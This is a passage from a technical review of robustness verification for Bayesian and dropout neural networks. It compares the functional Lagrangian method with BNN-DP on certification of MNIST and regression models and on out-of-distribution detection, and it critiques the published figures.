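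According to a mirror of the GitHub page for Google DeepMind's *jax_verify*, the owner archived the repository on 21 October 2024 and made it read-only. Anyone correcting the enumeration would therefore have to work in a separate copy.

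## Finite ranges: activation bounds and truncated weight distributions

Every layer problem is a maximisation over a box of activations, and without that box linear multipliers give no useful bound. In the final layer, for example, the objective is a softmax probability minus θᵀx. If the logits x could take any value, any nonzero slope θ would make the maximum infinite. Setting θ to zero keeps the maximum finite, but the dual bound on the confidence is then at least 1, which is uninformative because confidence can never exceed 1.

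Berrada and colleagues therefore make two assumptions. Every input distribution in P₀ must have its support inside a box X₀, which is natural for images because pixel values are bounded. Each layer must also map every activation in its box Xₖ into the next box, Xₖ₊₁, with probability 1.

The assumption about layers is stricter than the soundness proof requires. A network that computes relu(a₁) − relu(a₂) from two copies of one input always outputs 0, so a box containing only 0 is valid for its output. This box violates the assumption as written, because the hidden layer's box includes the activations (1, 0), which would give an output of 1. But the proof only requires the boxes to contain the activations that occur when the network runs, and (1, 0) never occurs. A verifier can therefore take its boxes from any sound method, including methods that track dependencies between units.

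The width of the boxes limits what linear multipliers can prove, because the linear relaxation of a ReLU unit is less accurate over a wider range. If the unit's input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the relaxation allows outputs up to u|l|/(u + |l|) at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. This error was 0.67 in the earlier example with a range from −1 to 2, and it doubles if both bounds double. Tightening the range to between 0.5 and 2 would remove the error, because ReLU is a straight line there.

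### Boxes when inputs and weights both vary

With fixed weights, the sign of each weight determines which end of an activation's range gives the extreme value in interval arithmetic. With random weights, each unit receives a sum of products Wz in which both the weight W and the incoming activation z have a range. This sum is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either the weights or the activations when the other is fixed. Wicker and colleagues extended two kinds of bound propagation to this case in their 2020 paper on probabilistic safety.

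Their interval method uses the fact that the product of two bounded variables takes its smallest and largest values at the endpoints of their ranges. If a weight W lies between −0.1 and 0.5 and its input z between 1 and 2, the four products of endpoints are −0.1, −0.2, 0.5 and 1, so Wz lies between −0.2 and 1. Adding the lower limits of all the products and of the bias gives the lower limit of the unit's value before activation, and adding the upper limits gives its upper limit. Most activation functions are increasing, so applying the function to these two limits gives the range of the unit's output.

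The linear method also keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs and weights. It uses inequalities that G. P. McCormick published in 1976. If W is at most W_U and z is at least z_L, then (W_U − W)(z − z_L) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

Wz ≤ W_U z + z_L W − W_U z_L.

A similar inequality with the weight's lower limit, W_L, bounds the product from below. The right-hand side has no product of two unknowns, so the verifier can combine it with linear bounds on the activation function and carry the result through the later layers.

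The linear method gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic when uncertainties cancel. Let W lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and z between 0 and 1, and let a later layer compute Wz − z. Interval arithmetic bounds Wz between 0 and 1.1, which gives a difference between −1 and 1.1. The linear method bounds Wz between 0.9z and 1.1z, so the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which is its exact range.

For a single product, the linear bounds can be looser than the interval bounds. If W and z both lie between −1 and 1, the inequality above allows values up to 3, although the product never exceeds 1. This looseness does not arise when z cannot be negative, as after a ReLU. The linear method also needs more computation. Wicker and colleagues found that it took about five times as long as the interval method on a network that warns of aircraft collisions.

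### What tighter boxes are worth

Berrada and colleagues used the linear method for their classification experiments, then repeated them with interval arithmetic. The table shows the share of the first 500 MNIST test images they could certify. In the column for linear bounds alone, the certificate comes from bound propagation without multipliers.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Largest pixel change | Functional Lagrangian, interval boxes | Linear bounds alone | Functional Lagrangian, linear-method boxes |
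|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 65.2% | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 64.6% | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 57.0% | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 36.9% | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 63.4% | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 19.6% | 39.4% | 42.4% |

In every row, linear bounds alone certify more images than the functional Lagrangian does with interval boxes, so for these networks, better boxes helped more than better multipliers. Interval boxes lower the functional Lagrangian's certified share by 12 to 18 percentage points with one hidden layer and by 23 to 33 points with two, probably because excess width in one layer's box widens the next. For the largest network, the certified share falls by more than half, from 42.4% to 19.6%.

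Computing the tighter boxes took about 17 seconds per image, compared with less than 2 seconds for interval boxes, but this was still short next to the search over multipliers, which added more than 500 seconds. Berrada and colleagues list their method's dependence on the boxes as one of its two main limitations, and note that verifiers for deterministic networks share it.

For OOD detection, they computed the boxes with a bilinear extension of a 2020 solver by Rudy Bunel and colleagues. They scored the results by guaranteed AUC, which measures how well proven confidence bounds separate familiar images from OOD ones. The dropout networks have random weights in only one layer, so the choice of method mattered less. Replacing interval arithmetic in that layer raised the guaranteed AUC from 21.7% to 25.6% for the smallest CIFAR-10 network and from 28.6% to 29.5% for the largest.

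On a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 128 units, interval boxes did slightly better than the solver's boxes at the smallest perturbation, with 67.5% against 65.0%. A box that lies inside another can't worsen the best dual bound, so either the solver's boxes were not always tighter, or the search over multipliers stopped further from its optimum when it used them.

### Cutting off the tails

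Dropout satisfies the assumption about layers without any change to the network, because each weight is either its trained value or zero. Gaussian weights violate the assumption because they can exceed any limit, so Berrada and colleagues cut each Gaussian off at three standard deviations on either side of its mean and verified the network with this truncated posterior.

Truncating each weight separately keeps the calculation simple. The weights remain independent, and their means don't change because the truncation is symmetric. With linear multipliers, truncation therefore affects the dual bound only by making the boxes finite.

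Adams and colleagues object that truncating the posterior leaves out almost all of it. They calculate that the truncated version covers only 0.1% of the original for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, and they call the resulting bounds "optimistic and not mathematically guaranteed to hold".

Their figure is easy to reproduce. A Gaussian weight lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. If there are N independent weights, counting biases, the probability that all of them do is

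m = 0.9973^N.

The kept mass is the share of the original posterior's probability that remains after truncation. A network with one input, two hidden layers of 48 units and one output has 2,497 weights, which gives a kept mass of 0.12%.

Image classifiers have many more weights. The MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs has 100,480 weights in its first layer, 16,512 in its second and 1,290 in its third, a total of 118,282. The 2021 results table lists only 2,000 parameters for this network, which does not fit its architecture. The same formula gives a kept mass of about 10⁻¹³⁹ for the 118,282 weights, a figure Adams and colleagues do not report.

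The averaged predictions of the two networks are probably close, even though the kept mass is this small. A single weight outside the cut excludes a whole draw from the kept mass, and practically every draw from the original posterior has at least one. But in an average draw, only about 319 of the 118,282 weights lie outside the cut, and they exceed it by an average of only 0.28 standard deviations. Proving that the predictions are close would require a bound on how far those weights can move the logits.

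### What the certificate implies for the original network

Suppose a verifier has proved that the truncated network's expected score is at most B for every permitted input, and that the score always lies between 0 and 1, as a softmax probability does. A draw from the original posterior falls inside the cut with probability m, and the average over such draws is the truncated network's expected score. Nothing is known about the other draws, so the bound has to assume that they score 1. Hence

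expected score of the original network ≤ mB + (1 − m).

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general inequality. They cover part of the weight space with several separate boxes, multiply each box's probability by the highest score in it, and assign the highest possible score to the remaining probability. Their bound is valid for unbounded posteriors, and they point out that the 2021 method requires a posterior clipped to a finite range. The truncated network's bound B averages over the weights in a single box, so it can be lower than the highest score in that box.

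The next table applies the simpler formula to a truncated network with a proven confidence of at most 0.5. These figures follow from the normal distribution and do not appear in any of the papers.

| Cut, in standard deviations | Kept mass, 2,497 weights | Kept mass, 118,282 weights | Weights outside the cut in an average draw, larger network | Confidence bound for the original larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
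| 3 | 0.12% | about 10⁻¹³⁷ % | 319 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.06% | 7.5 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 93% | 0.07 | 0.533 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.0002 | 0.5001 |

Truncating the weights at three standard deviations gives no useful guarantee for the larger original network, because the bound is less than 10⁻¹³⁹ below 1. With truncation at five standard deviations, most of the guarantee carries over.

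The classification requirement needs a further margin, because its score lies between −1 and 1 and must be at most zero. The same formula applies, so the original network is certified only if B ≤ −(1 − m)/m. With a cut at five standard deviations, the truncated network's score must favor the correct label by at least 0.07. Since B cannot be below −1, a certificate for the truncated network can extend to the original only if the kept mass m is at least one half. For 118,282 weights, the cut must then be at about 4.5 standard deviations or more.

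### Replies to the objection

The objection is correct about the original posterior, but Berrada and colleagues do not claim to have verified that posterior. They describe the truncation in their experiments and list as a limitation that the method handles only distributions with a finite range. Their abstract, however, reports the accuracy gain for "a BNN trained on MNIST" without mentioning the truncation.

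A user can also deploy the truncated network itself. The program that draws the weights then redraws any weight more than three standard deviations from its mean, which happens about once in 370 draws. The certificate applies directly to this network, so the probability mass kept by truncation no longer matters. There is no strong reason to keep the original tails, because the Gaussian only approximates a posterior that is too hard to compute. In 2021, Mathias Lechner and colleagues modified a network's posterior by restricting the weights to values they could prove safe.

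This reply does not help someone who has to assess a network already in use with its full Gaussian weights. They could truncate the weights farther from their means, but this widens every weight's range. Moving the cutoff from three standard deviations to five makes each range 5/3 times as wide. If the weights' means are small compared with their standard deviations, the widening compounds across layers, and after three layers of weights the logits' range can be up to (5/3)³, or about 4.6, times as wide.

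Adams and colleagues measured the effect of a wider truncation range on two networks trained to fit a noisy sine curve. They used the functional Lagrangian to bound the mean output over a short interval of inputs.

| Network | Bounds with a cut at 1 standard deviation | Bounds with a cut at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 2,048 units | −1.68 to 0.59 | −7.07 to 9.31 |
| Two hidden layers of 64 units | 0.23 to 0.71 | −0.65 to 1.54 |

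The wider truncation made the bounds about seven times as wide for the first network and four to five times as wide for the second. Both truncations are symmetric, so the true mean changes little between them, and most of the extra width is looseness. A sine curve stays between −1 and 1, so the bounds of −7.07 and 9.31 are of little use.

### Boxes that hold with high probability

Much of this looseness comes from limiting the weights rather than the activations. In the earlier example with 100 random weights, truncating each weight at three standard deviations lets their sum range from −30 to 30. Even without truncation, the sum stays between −5 and 5 with probability 0.9999994.

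Berrada and colleagues write that their assumption could be relaxed so that the activations stay in their boxes only with high probability, but in discussing limitations they say that removing the need for a finite range would require further work. The soundness proof supports the more cautious statement, because it averages each multiplier over all runs of the network, and a linear multiplier can be arbitrarily large outside the box. So a low probability of leaving the box is not enough, and the verifier also has to bound what those rare runs add to the average.

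Discarding the runs that leave the box would create a different problem, because the dual requires the weights of different layers to be independent. Whether a run stays inside depends on the weights of several layers together, so those weights would be dependent among the remaining runs. Adams and colleagues avoid both problems with a dynamic programming method that puts boxes around the activations and bounds the contribution of the tails separately.

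## Certified classification by Bayesian networks

Berrada and colleagues tested the classification requirement on six Bayesian networks that Wicker and colleagues had trained on MNIST in 2020. They ran the verifier on the first 500 test images, using linear multipliers, activation bounds from the linear method, and weights cut off at three standard deviations.

### The 2021 results on MNIST

An attack sets an upper limit on what a sound verifier can certify, because any image on which the attack succeeds violates the requirement. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, gives the method's gain over bound propagation as a fraction of the largest gain possible under this limit.

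| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Largest pixel change | Bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian | Accuracy under attack | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% | 65% |
| 1 | 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% | 64% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% | 58% |
| 2 | 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% | 81% |
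| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% | 8% |

On five of the six networks, the functional Lagrangian closes more than half of the gap and leaves between 9 and 47 of the 500 images undecided. The largest of the six gains, from 60.2% to 74.6%, is the one quoted in the abstract. The average gain is just under 10 percentage points.

The ceiling is approximate. Berrada and colleagues do not describe the attack, and a stronger one would lower the ceiling and so raise the share of the gap closed. An attack on a random network also has to estimate the averaged softmax from a finite number of draws, so its result can be wrong for images on which two labels are nearly tied.

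The exception is the network with two layers of 1,024 units, where the multipliers certified only 15 more images and left 162 undecided. Loose activation bounds are a more likely cause than width alone, since the network with two layers of 512 units did better than the one with 256. On the 1,024-unit network, switching from interval arithmetic to the linear method had raised the share of images that bound propagation certifies without multipliers by 21 percentage points, seven times the gain from the multipliers.

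On a P100 graphics processor, the search over multipliers added about 520 seconds per image, or about three days for 500 images. For the largest network, this is nearly five hours of computation for each additional certified image. The added time is almost the same for all six networks, which suggests that most of it is spent on the search on the softmax layer, whose size depends only on the number of labels.

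### The radii in grey levels

MNIST images have 256 grey levels, which are scaled to the range 0 to 1 for the networks. A change of 0.025 is therefore about 6 grey levels, and a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues certified most digits for a deterministic network at a radius of 0.1, which is about 25 levels.

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store, so the only image such a file can hold within 0.001 of a test image is the test image itself. The results for two hidden layers therefore have little relevance to an attacker who edits image files, though they do cover small errors that arise after the file is read, such as rounding during preprocessing.

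They are more informative about random weights. At this radius the adversary has almost no influence, so nearly all the difficulty is in proving that the average over the weights favours the correct label. For a single image, sampling can show this with near certainty. If the true average does not favour the correct label over a wrong one, the chance that the correct label still leads by at least 0.1 in an average over 2,800 draws is below one in a million, by Hoeffding's inequality. The functional Lagrangian removes this chance of error and covers every point within the radius.

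Such a small change is also unlikely to cause many errors. If the largest network has an accuracy of 74.8% under the attack, it probably also misclassifies many unaltered digits. Berrada and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered images.

### BNN-DP: bounds on the value functions

In 2023, Adams and colleagues certified the same averaged prediction without truncating the posterior. Some later verifiers bound a different quantity. For example, in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio search for safe sets of weights to bound the probability of drawing a safe network.

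Their method, BNN-DP (for dynamic programming), works backward from the output through the value functions Vₖ, which are also the optimal functional multipliers. It encloses each Vₖ between two piecewise affine functions rather than computing Vₖ exactly. These functions are linear plus a constant on each region of the activation space.

If V̂ₖ is an upper bound on Vₖ everywhere, then its average over the random weights of the preceding layer is an upper bound on Vₖ₋₁. The verifier replaces this average with a new piecewise affine upper bound, V̂ₖ₋₁, and repeats the step backward through the network until it reaches the input. It computes lower bounds the same way.

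The upper bounds V̂ₖ are valid functional multipliers. Setting λₖ = V̂ₖ gives the layer problems after the input maxima of at most zero, because each V̂ₖ is at least the average of the next one. The dual bound is then no higher than the BNN-DP bound. In the terms of the 2021 framework, BNN-DP constructs a set of multipliers in one backward pass, whereas Algorithm 1 searches for one with thousands of gradient steps.

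### Dividing up the activations

BNN-DP first runs forward through the network and puts a box around each layer's values before the activation function. For a given input z to the layer, unit i's value is Gaussian with mean mᵢ(z) and standard deviation rᵢ(z). The box must contain the layer's values with probability close to 1 for every z in the region under consideration.

Boxes of this kind can be much narrower than those from a cut on each weight. To contain all 512 units of a layer with 99.9% probability, each interval must extend about 4.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean. For the earlier sum of 100 weights, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, such an interval runs from −4.8 to 4.8, compared with −30 to 30 after the cut on each weight.

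The published formula for the box swaps minimum and maximum, so it takes the smallest of the upper limits over all z and the largest of the lower limits. For example, if a unit has mean z and standard deviation 1, z lies between 0 and 10, and the intervals extend three standard deviations, the formula gives an upper limit of 3 and a lower limit of 7 instead of 13 and −3. A misplaced box does not by itself invalidate a certificate, because BNN-DP bounds the probability of each region separately, but it makes the result looser.

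The verifier can split the box into smaller ones. Everything outside the box forms one further region, which has no limits.

### The softmax on each region

On a box with lower limits l and upper limits u, the softmax probability of label i is highest when its own logit is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

highest value = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + Σ exp(lⱼ)), where the sum runs over the other labels.

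BNN-DP assumes a probability of 1 outside the box. It multiplies each region's highest value by that region's probability and adds the results. This avoids the repeated search on the softmax layer and the 59,049 cases that the 2021 method enumerates for ten labels.

The quality of the bound depends on the number of regions. Suppose one label's logit y is the sum of 100 weights and the other label's logit is 0. The exact averaged confidence is then 0.5.

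| Regions for y | Number of regions | Bound on the averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4, and the rest | 2 | 0.98 |
| −1 to 1, and the rest | 2 | 0.82 |
| Intervals of length 2 from −4 to 4, and the rest | 5 | 0.68 |
| Intervals of length 1 from −4 to 4, and the rest | 9 | 0.60 |

Linear multipliers with a cut at three standard deviations give 0.87 here, so BNN-DP can do either better or worse depending on the regions.

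Splitting requires much more computation as the number of logits grows. Dividing each of ten logits into four intervals gives over a million boxes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for refinement grows exponentially with the number of units, but report that two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all their experiments.

With two regions for the logits, the classification test becomes a single inequality. Let P be the probability that the logits lie in the box. The network's averaged prediction prefers label i to label j if

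exp(uⱼ) − exp(lᵢ) + ((1 − P)/P) · Σ exp(uₖ) ≤ 0, where the sum runs over all labels.

Suppose the correct logit lies between 3 and 5 and the nine others between −1 and 1, with P = 0.99. The left-hand side is 2.7 − 20.1 + 1.7 = −15.6, so the prediction is correct. The test can succeed only if the correct label's lower limit is above the wrong label's upper limit. It cannot take into account that two logits rise and fall together.

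### Back through Gaussian weights

On a region where the upper bound is affine, the verifier needs the average of each unit's output. The value of a unit before the ReLU is Gaussian with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the average of its ReLU has a closed form:

g(μ, σ) = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·exp(−μ²/(2σ²))/√(2π).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.40, while the ReLU of the mean is 0. Here BNN-DP uses the variance of the weights, which linear multipliers do not include.

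Both μ and σ depend on the activations of the previous layer, so g is still a nonlinear function of those activations. Adams and colleagues prove that g is convex, so a tangent plane gives an affine lower bound. For the upper bound, they lay a plane over points on the edge of the region that μ and σ can occupy. The method also works for other activation functions once piecewise affine functions bound them from above and below.

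If the network has several regions, the verifier also needs the part of the average that comes from each. A formula with the same ingredients covers bounded boxes. For a region that extends from some threshold to infinity, the published bound on the ReLU's contribution is

½·max(μ, 0) + σ/√(2π).

This formula gives too low a value when the threshold is well below the mean. With μ = 10, σ = 1 and a threshold of 0, it gives 5.4, but the contribution is 10. The error comes from a step in the proof that sets a negative number to zero. The formula holds if the region starts at or above the mean, as does the region beyond the upper edge of a box centred on the mean. Removing the factor ½ makes the formula valid for every region but loosens the bound.

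Regression with one hidden layer avoids these difficulties. The requirement concerns the mean output, so there is no softmax, the last value function is exactly affine, and the verifier does not have to divide the activations.

### Regression

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with the older functional Lagrangian method on two regression tasks: a noisy sine function of two inputs, and Kin8nm, a standard dataset from a simulated robot arm. They let each input vary within a small radius and measured the average width, over 100 test points, of the certified interval for the network's mean output. They ran the functional Lagrangian with the posterior cut off at five and at three standard deviations.

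| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Input radius | Sine: BNN-DP | Sine: FL, 5 | Sine: FL, 3 | Kin8nm: BNN-DP | Kin8nm: FL, 5 | Kin8nm: FL, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.040 | 45.4 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 512 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 0.041 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.109 | 718 | 101 | 0.070 | 31.3 | 10.8 |
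| 2 | 128 | 0.001 | 0.239 | 112 | 20.1 | 0.240 | 1,460 | 421 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 599 | 92.1 | 0.968 | 9,421 | 2,716 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.0005 | 0.477 | 699 | 74.8 | 0.348 | 12,639 | 59,305 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.0005 | 0.629 | 11,214 | 1,143 | 0.964 | 433,149 | 232,812 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 275,408 | 2,882 | 69.5 | 3,441,471 | 21,877,545 |

BNN-DP gives narrower intervals in every row. They are from about 7 to over 300,000 times narrower than those from the cut at three standard deviations. With one hidden layer, the BNN-DP intervals stay near 0.04 regardless of the number of units. With three layers of 256 units, its interval for the sine network has a width of 14, which is also too wide to be informative.

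Two entries in the table cannot be the best bounds that linear multipliers allow. On Kin8nm, for the networks with three layers of 64 units and three layers of 256 units, the functional Lagrangian's intervals are wider with the cut at three standard deviations than with the cut at five. Both cuts leave the mean weights unchanged, and the tighter one gives smaller boxes. With the three-deviation cut, the multipliers from the five-deviation run would therefore have given an interval at most 12,639 wide for the 64-unit network, instead of 59,305.

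The search must have stopped far from its optimum in these runs, and may have in others. Its running times on the regression tasks averaged under 8 seconds on an eight-core processor. A short or poorly tuned search may therefore explain some of BNN-DP's advantage, but probably not all of it, because the gap is also large for networks with one hidden layer, where the search is easiest.

### Classification

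For classification, Adams and colleagues measured the largest radius at which they could certify that the prediction does not change, and again averaged it over 100 images. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing. The table gives the published radii in grey levels, where one level is 0.0039 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | MNIST: BNN-DP | MNIST: FL, 5 | MNIST: FL, 3 | Fashion: BNN-DP | Fashion: FL, 5 | Fashion: FL, 3 |
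|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 3.83 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 3.26 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 128 | 3.70 | 2.32 | 3.34 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 256 | 3.49 | 2.09 | 2.30 | 2.07 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 512 | 3.34 | 1.79 | 1.86 | 2.35 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 64 | 1.86 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 128 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 256 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
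| 3 | 64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

BNN-DP's advantage is much smaller than in regression. On both datasets, its radii are on average 69% larger than those of the functional Lagrangian with a cut at three standard deviations. Adams and colleagues report an average improvement of 93% on Fashion-MNIST, but the rounded radii in their table give about 86% over the version with a cut at five standard deviations.

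BNN-DP's average radius on MNIST falls from nearly 4 grey levels with one hidden layer of 64 units to less than 1 with three. The 2021 experiment used different networks, so these radii do not show how many of its 500 digits BNN-DP would certify.

Adams and colleagues also claim that BNN-DP is around three orders of magnitude faster on Fashion-MNIST. The functional Lagrangian's listed averages for the fully connected networks include times between 760 and 859 seconds, so BNN-DP would have to take less than a second. But the same row includes 22.1 seconds, apparently for BNN-DP, which would make it about 35 times faster. On convolutional networks it was 86 to 147 times faster. Adams and colleagues ran their experiments on a CPU, whereas Berrada and colleagues had used a GPU for classification. BNN-DP is clearly faster, but these figures support a difference of one and a half to two orders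 of magnitude.

### Convolutional networks

The functional Lagrangian certified larger radii on four small Bayesian convolutional networks, which use dropout in the convolutional layers and Gaussian weights in the fully connected ones. The radii in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Convolutional layers | BNN-DP | FL, 5 | FL, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.00065 | 0.00112 | 0.00122 |
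| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.00061 | 0.00109 | 0.00117 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.00007 | 0.00009 | 0.00010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 0.00021 |

These radii are 1.3 to 1.9 times as large, though Adams and colleagues describe them as slightly larger. That ratio is about the size of BNN-DP's advantage on the fully connected networks. All the radii are below a third of a grey level.

Adams and colleagues' explanation is that the functional Lagrangian certifies a smaller part of the posterior as networks grow. The sizes of the networks do not fit this. The first network in the table has about 80,000 Gaussian weights if its convolution uses no padding, so a cut at five standard deviations keeps about 95% of the posterior. The functional Lagrangian's radius is still 1.7 times as large as BNN-DP's. The fully connected MNIST network with 512 units has about 407,000 weights, so the same cut keeps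 only 79%, yet BNN-DP certified the larger radius for that network.

Another possible explanation is that BNN-DP loses more precision at the softmax. With few regions, it treats the logits as if each could reach its worst value independently, whereas linear multipliers retain some of the dependence between them. Suppose two logits are x + 1 and x, and the adversary chooses x between −1 and 1. The first is always larger, but their intervals overlap, so the single-box test fails. With linear multipliers, the score that must not exceed zero has an upper bound of −0.22, which proves that the first label wins. No experiment has tested whether this explains the results on the convolutional networks.

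### Does the older method assume the worst weights?

Adams and colleagues attribute BNN-DP's tighter bounds in regression to its averaging over the uncertainty of each layer, whereas the functional Lagrangian, they write, considers "the worst combination of parameters" in the truncated distribution. This is partly right, but with linear multipliers the layer problems contain only the mean weights. The worst weights enter through the activation bounds, which set the range of each maximisation.

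A single ReLU unit is enough to separate the two effects. Its input y is again the sum of 100 random weights, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the task is to bound the average of relu(y).

| Method | Cut at 3 standard deviations | Cut at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst weights | 30 | 50 |
| Linear multiplier, y/2 | 15 | 25 |
| Quadratic multiplier, (y + 1)²/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

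The exact average without a cut is 0.40, which BNN-DP obtains from its formula for g. The linear multiplier halves the worst-case bound because y has mean 0. But its bound must still cover a variable that equals −30 half of the time and 30 the other half, since that variable also has mean 0. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the true average grows only with the square root of that number. In a deeper network, the wide box of one layer also widens the next layer's box, which fits the growth of the regression intervals with depth.

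The quadratic multiplier comes close to the exact value because it also uses the variance of y, and its bound does not depend on where the cut lies. The weakness that Adams and colleagues found therefore comes from linear multipliers. The functional Lagrangian framework allows other multipliers, but they make the layer problems harder.

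## Certified detection of out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier trained on digits also assigns a digit label to a photograph or a letter, so a system that may receive unfamiliar images needs a way to reject them. The simplest way is to set a threshold on confidence. The system accepts an image if its largest averaged softmax value exceeds the threshold, and otherwise treats it as out-of-distribution (OOD), for instance by asking a person. An adversary can defeat this detector by slightly altering an OOD image to raise the classifier's confidence. A verifier can prove an upper bound on the confidence over all changes within the permitted radius. It computes one dual bound per label and takes the highest.

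### GAUC and AAUC

The usual score for a detector is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones as the threshold varies. It equals the fraction of pairs of one familiar and one OOD image in which the familiar image has the higher confidence. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and random confidences score 50% on average.

The guaranteed AUC (GAUC) replaces the confidence of each OOD image with its proven upper bound. Suppose two in-distribution images have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two OOD images have upper bounds of 0.8 and 0.55. The 0.9 exceeds both bounds, but the 0.6 exceeds only the 0.55, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the GAUC is 75%.

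The adversarial AUC (AAUC) instead uses the highest confidences an attack found. If the attack reached only 0.58 and 0.5 on the same two OOD images, all four pairs would be in the right order and the AAUC would be 100%. The true worst-case AUC lies between the two scores. Both are computed with the familiar images unchanged, so neither covers an adversary who lowers the confidence of a familiar image to make the system reject it. For a random network, the confidence of a familiar image is an average over draws, normally estimated by sampling.

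The standard AUC counts a tie as half a success, so a classifier that is equally confident about every image scores 50%. Under this rule, a network with 100% confidence in most familiar images would have a positive GAUC even if every upper bound on its confidence in unfamiliar images were also 100%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore count ties as failures.

The GAUC is a lower limit on the AUC when an adversary has altered every OOD image, and loose proofs lower it further. A GAUC below 50% therefore does not mean that the detector ranks unaltered images worse than chance. Reversing the ranking would help if an ordinary AUC were below 50%, but it does not help here because the GAUC is only a lower limit. Still, a detector that ignored the image and assigned random scores would have an AUC of 50% that no adversary could reduce. A GAUC of 30% proves that the adversary cannot win more than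 70% of the comparisons, but it does not prove that the network detects OOD images better than random scores would under attack.

A detector with a good GAUC also may not have a usable threshold. In the example with four images, a threshold just below 0.6 accepts both familiar images but is guaranteed to reject only one OOD image. A threshold of 0.8 is guaranteed to reject both OOD images, but it also rejects one familiar image. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) considered thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images. They found that no method of the time, including their own, could usefully limit the share of altered OOD images that are accepted.

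### Results for Bayesian and dropout networks

Berrada and colleagues computed GAUCs for three kinds of stochastic network, using linear multipliers throughout. The MLP is a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 128 units, whose weight distributions are truncated at three standard deviations. LeNet is a small convolutional network with a dropout rate of 0.5 on its last fully connected layer. The VGG networks have four convolutional layers, followed by a 128-unit layer with a dropout rate of 0.2. The number in a VGG network's name is the number of filters in its first layer.

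For the MLP and LeNet, the familiar images are MNIST digits and the OOD images come from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters. For the VGG networks, the familiar images come from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes. The times are medians over 500 images on one or two processor cores, and the last column gives the time the functional Lagrangian adds to bound propagation.

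| Network | Radius | GAUC, bound propagation | GAUC, functional Lagrangian | AAUC | Bound propagation, seconds | Added seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| MLP | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% | 40.1 | 37.4 |
| MLP | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% | 38.4 | 36.2 |
| LeNet | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| LeNet | 0.03 | 0.0% | 14.1% | 57.6% | 52.4 | 51.1 |
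| LeNet | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 50.8 | 35.0 |
| VGG-32 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.8% | 64.7% | 82.3 | 40.9 |
| VGG-64 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% | 371.7 | 48.7 |

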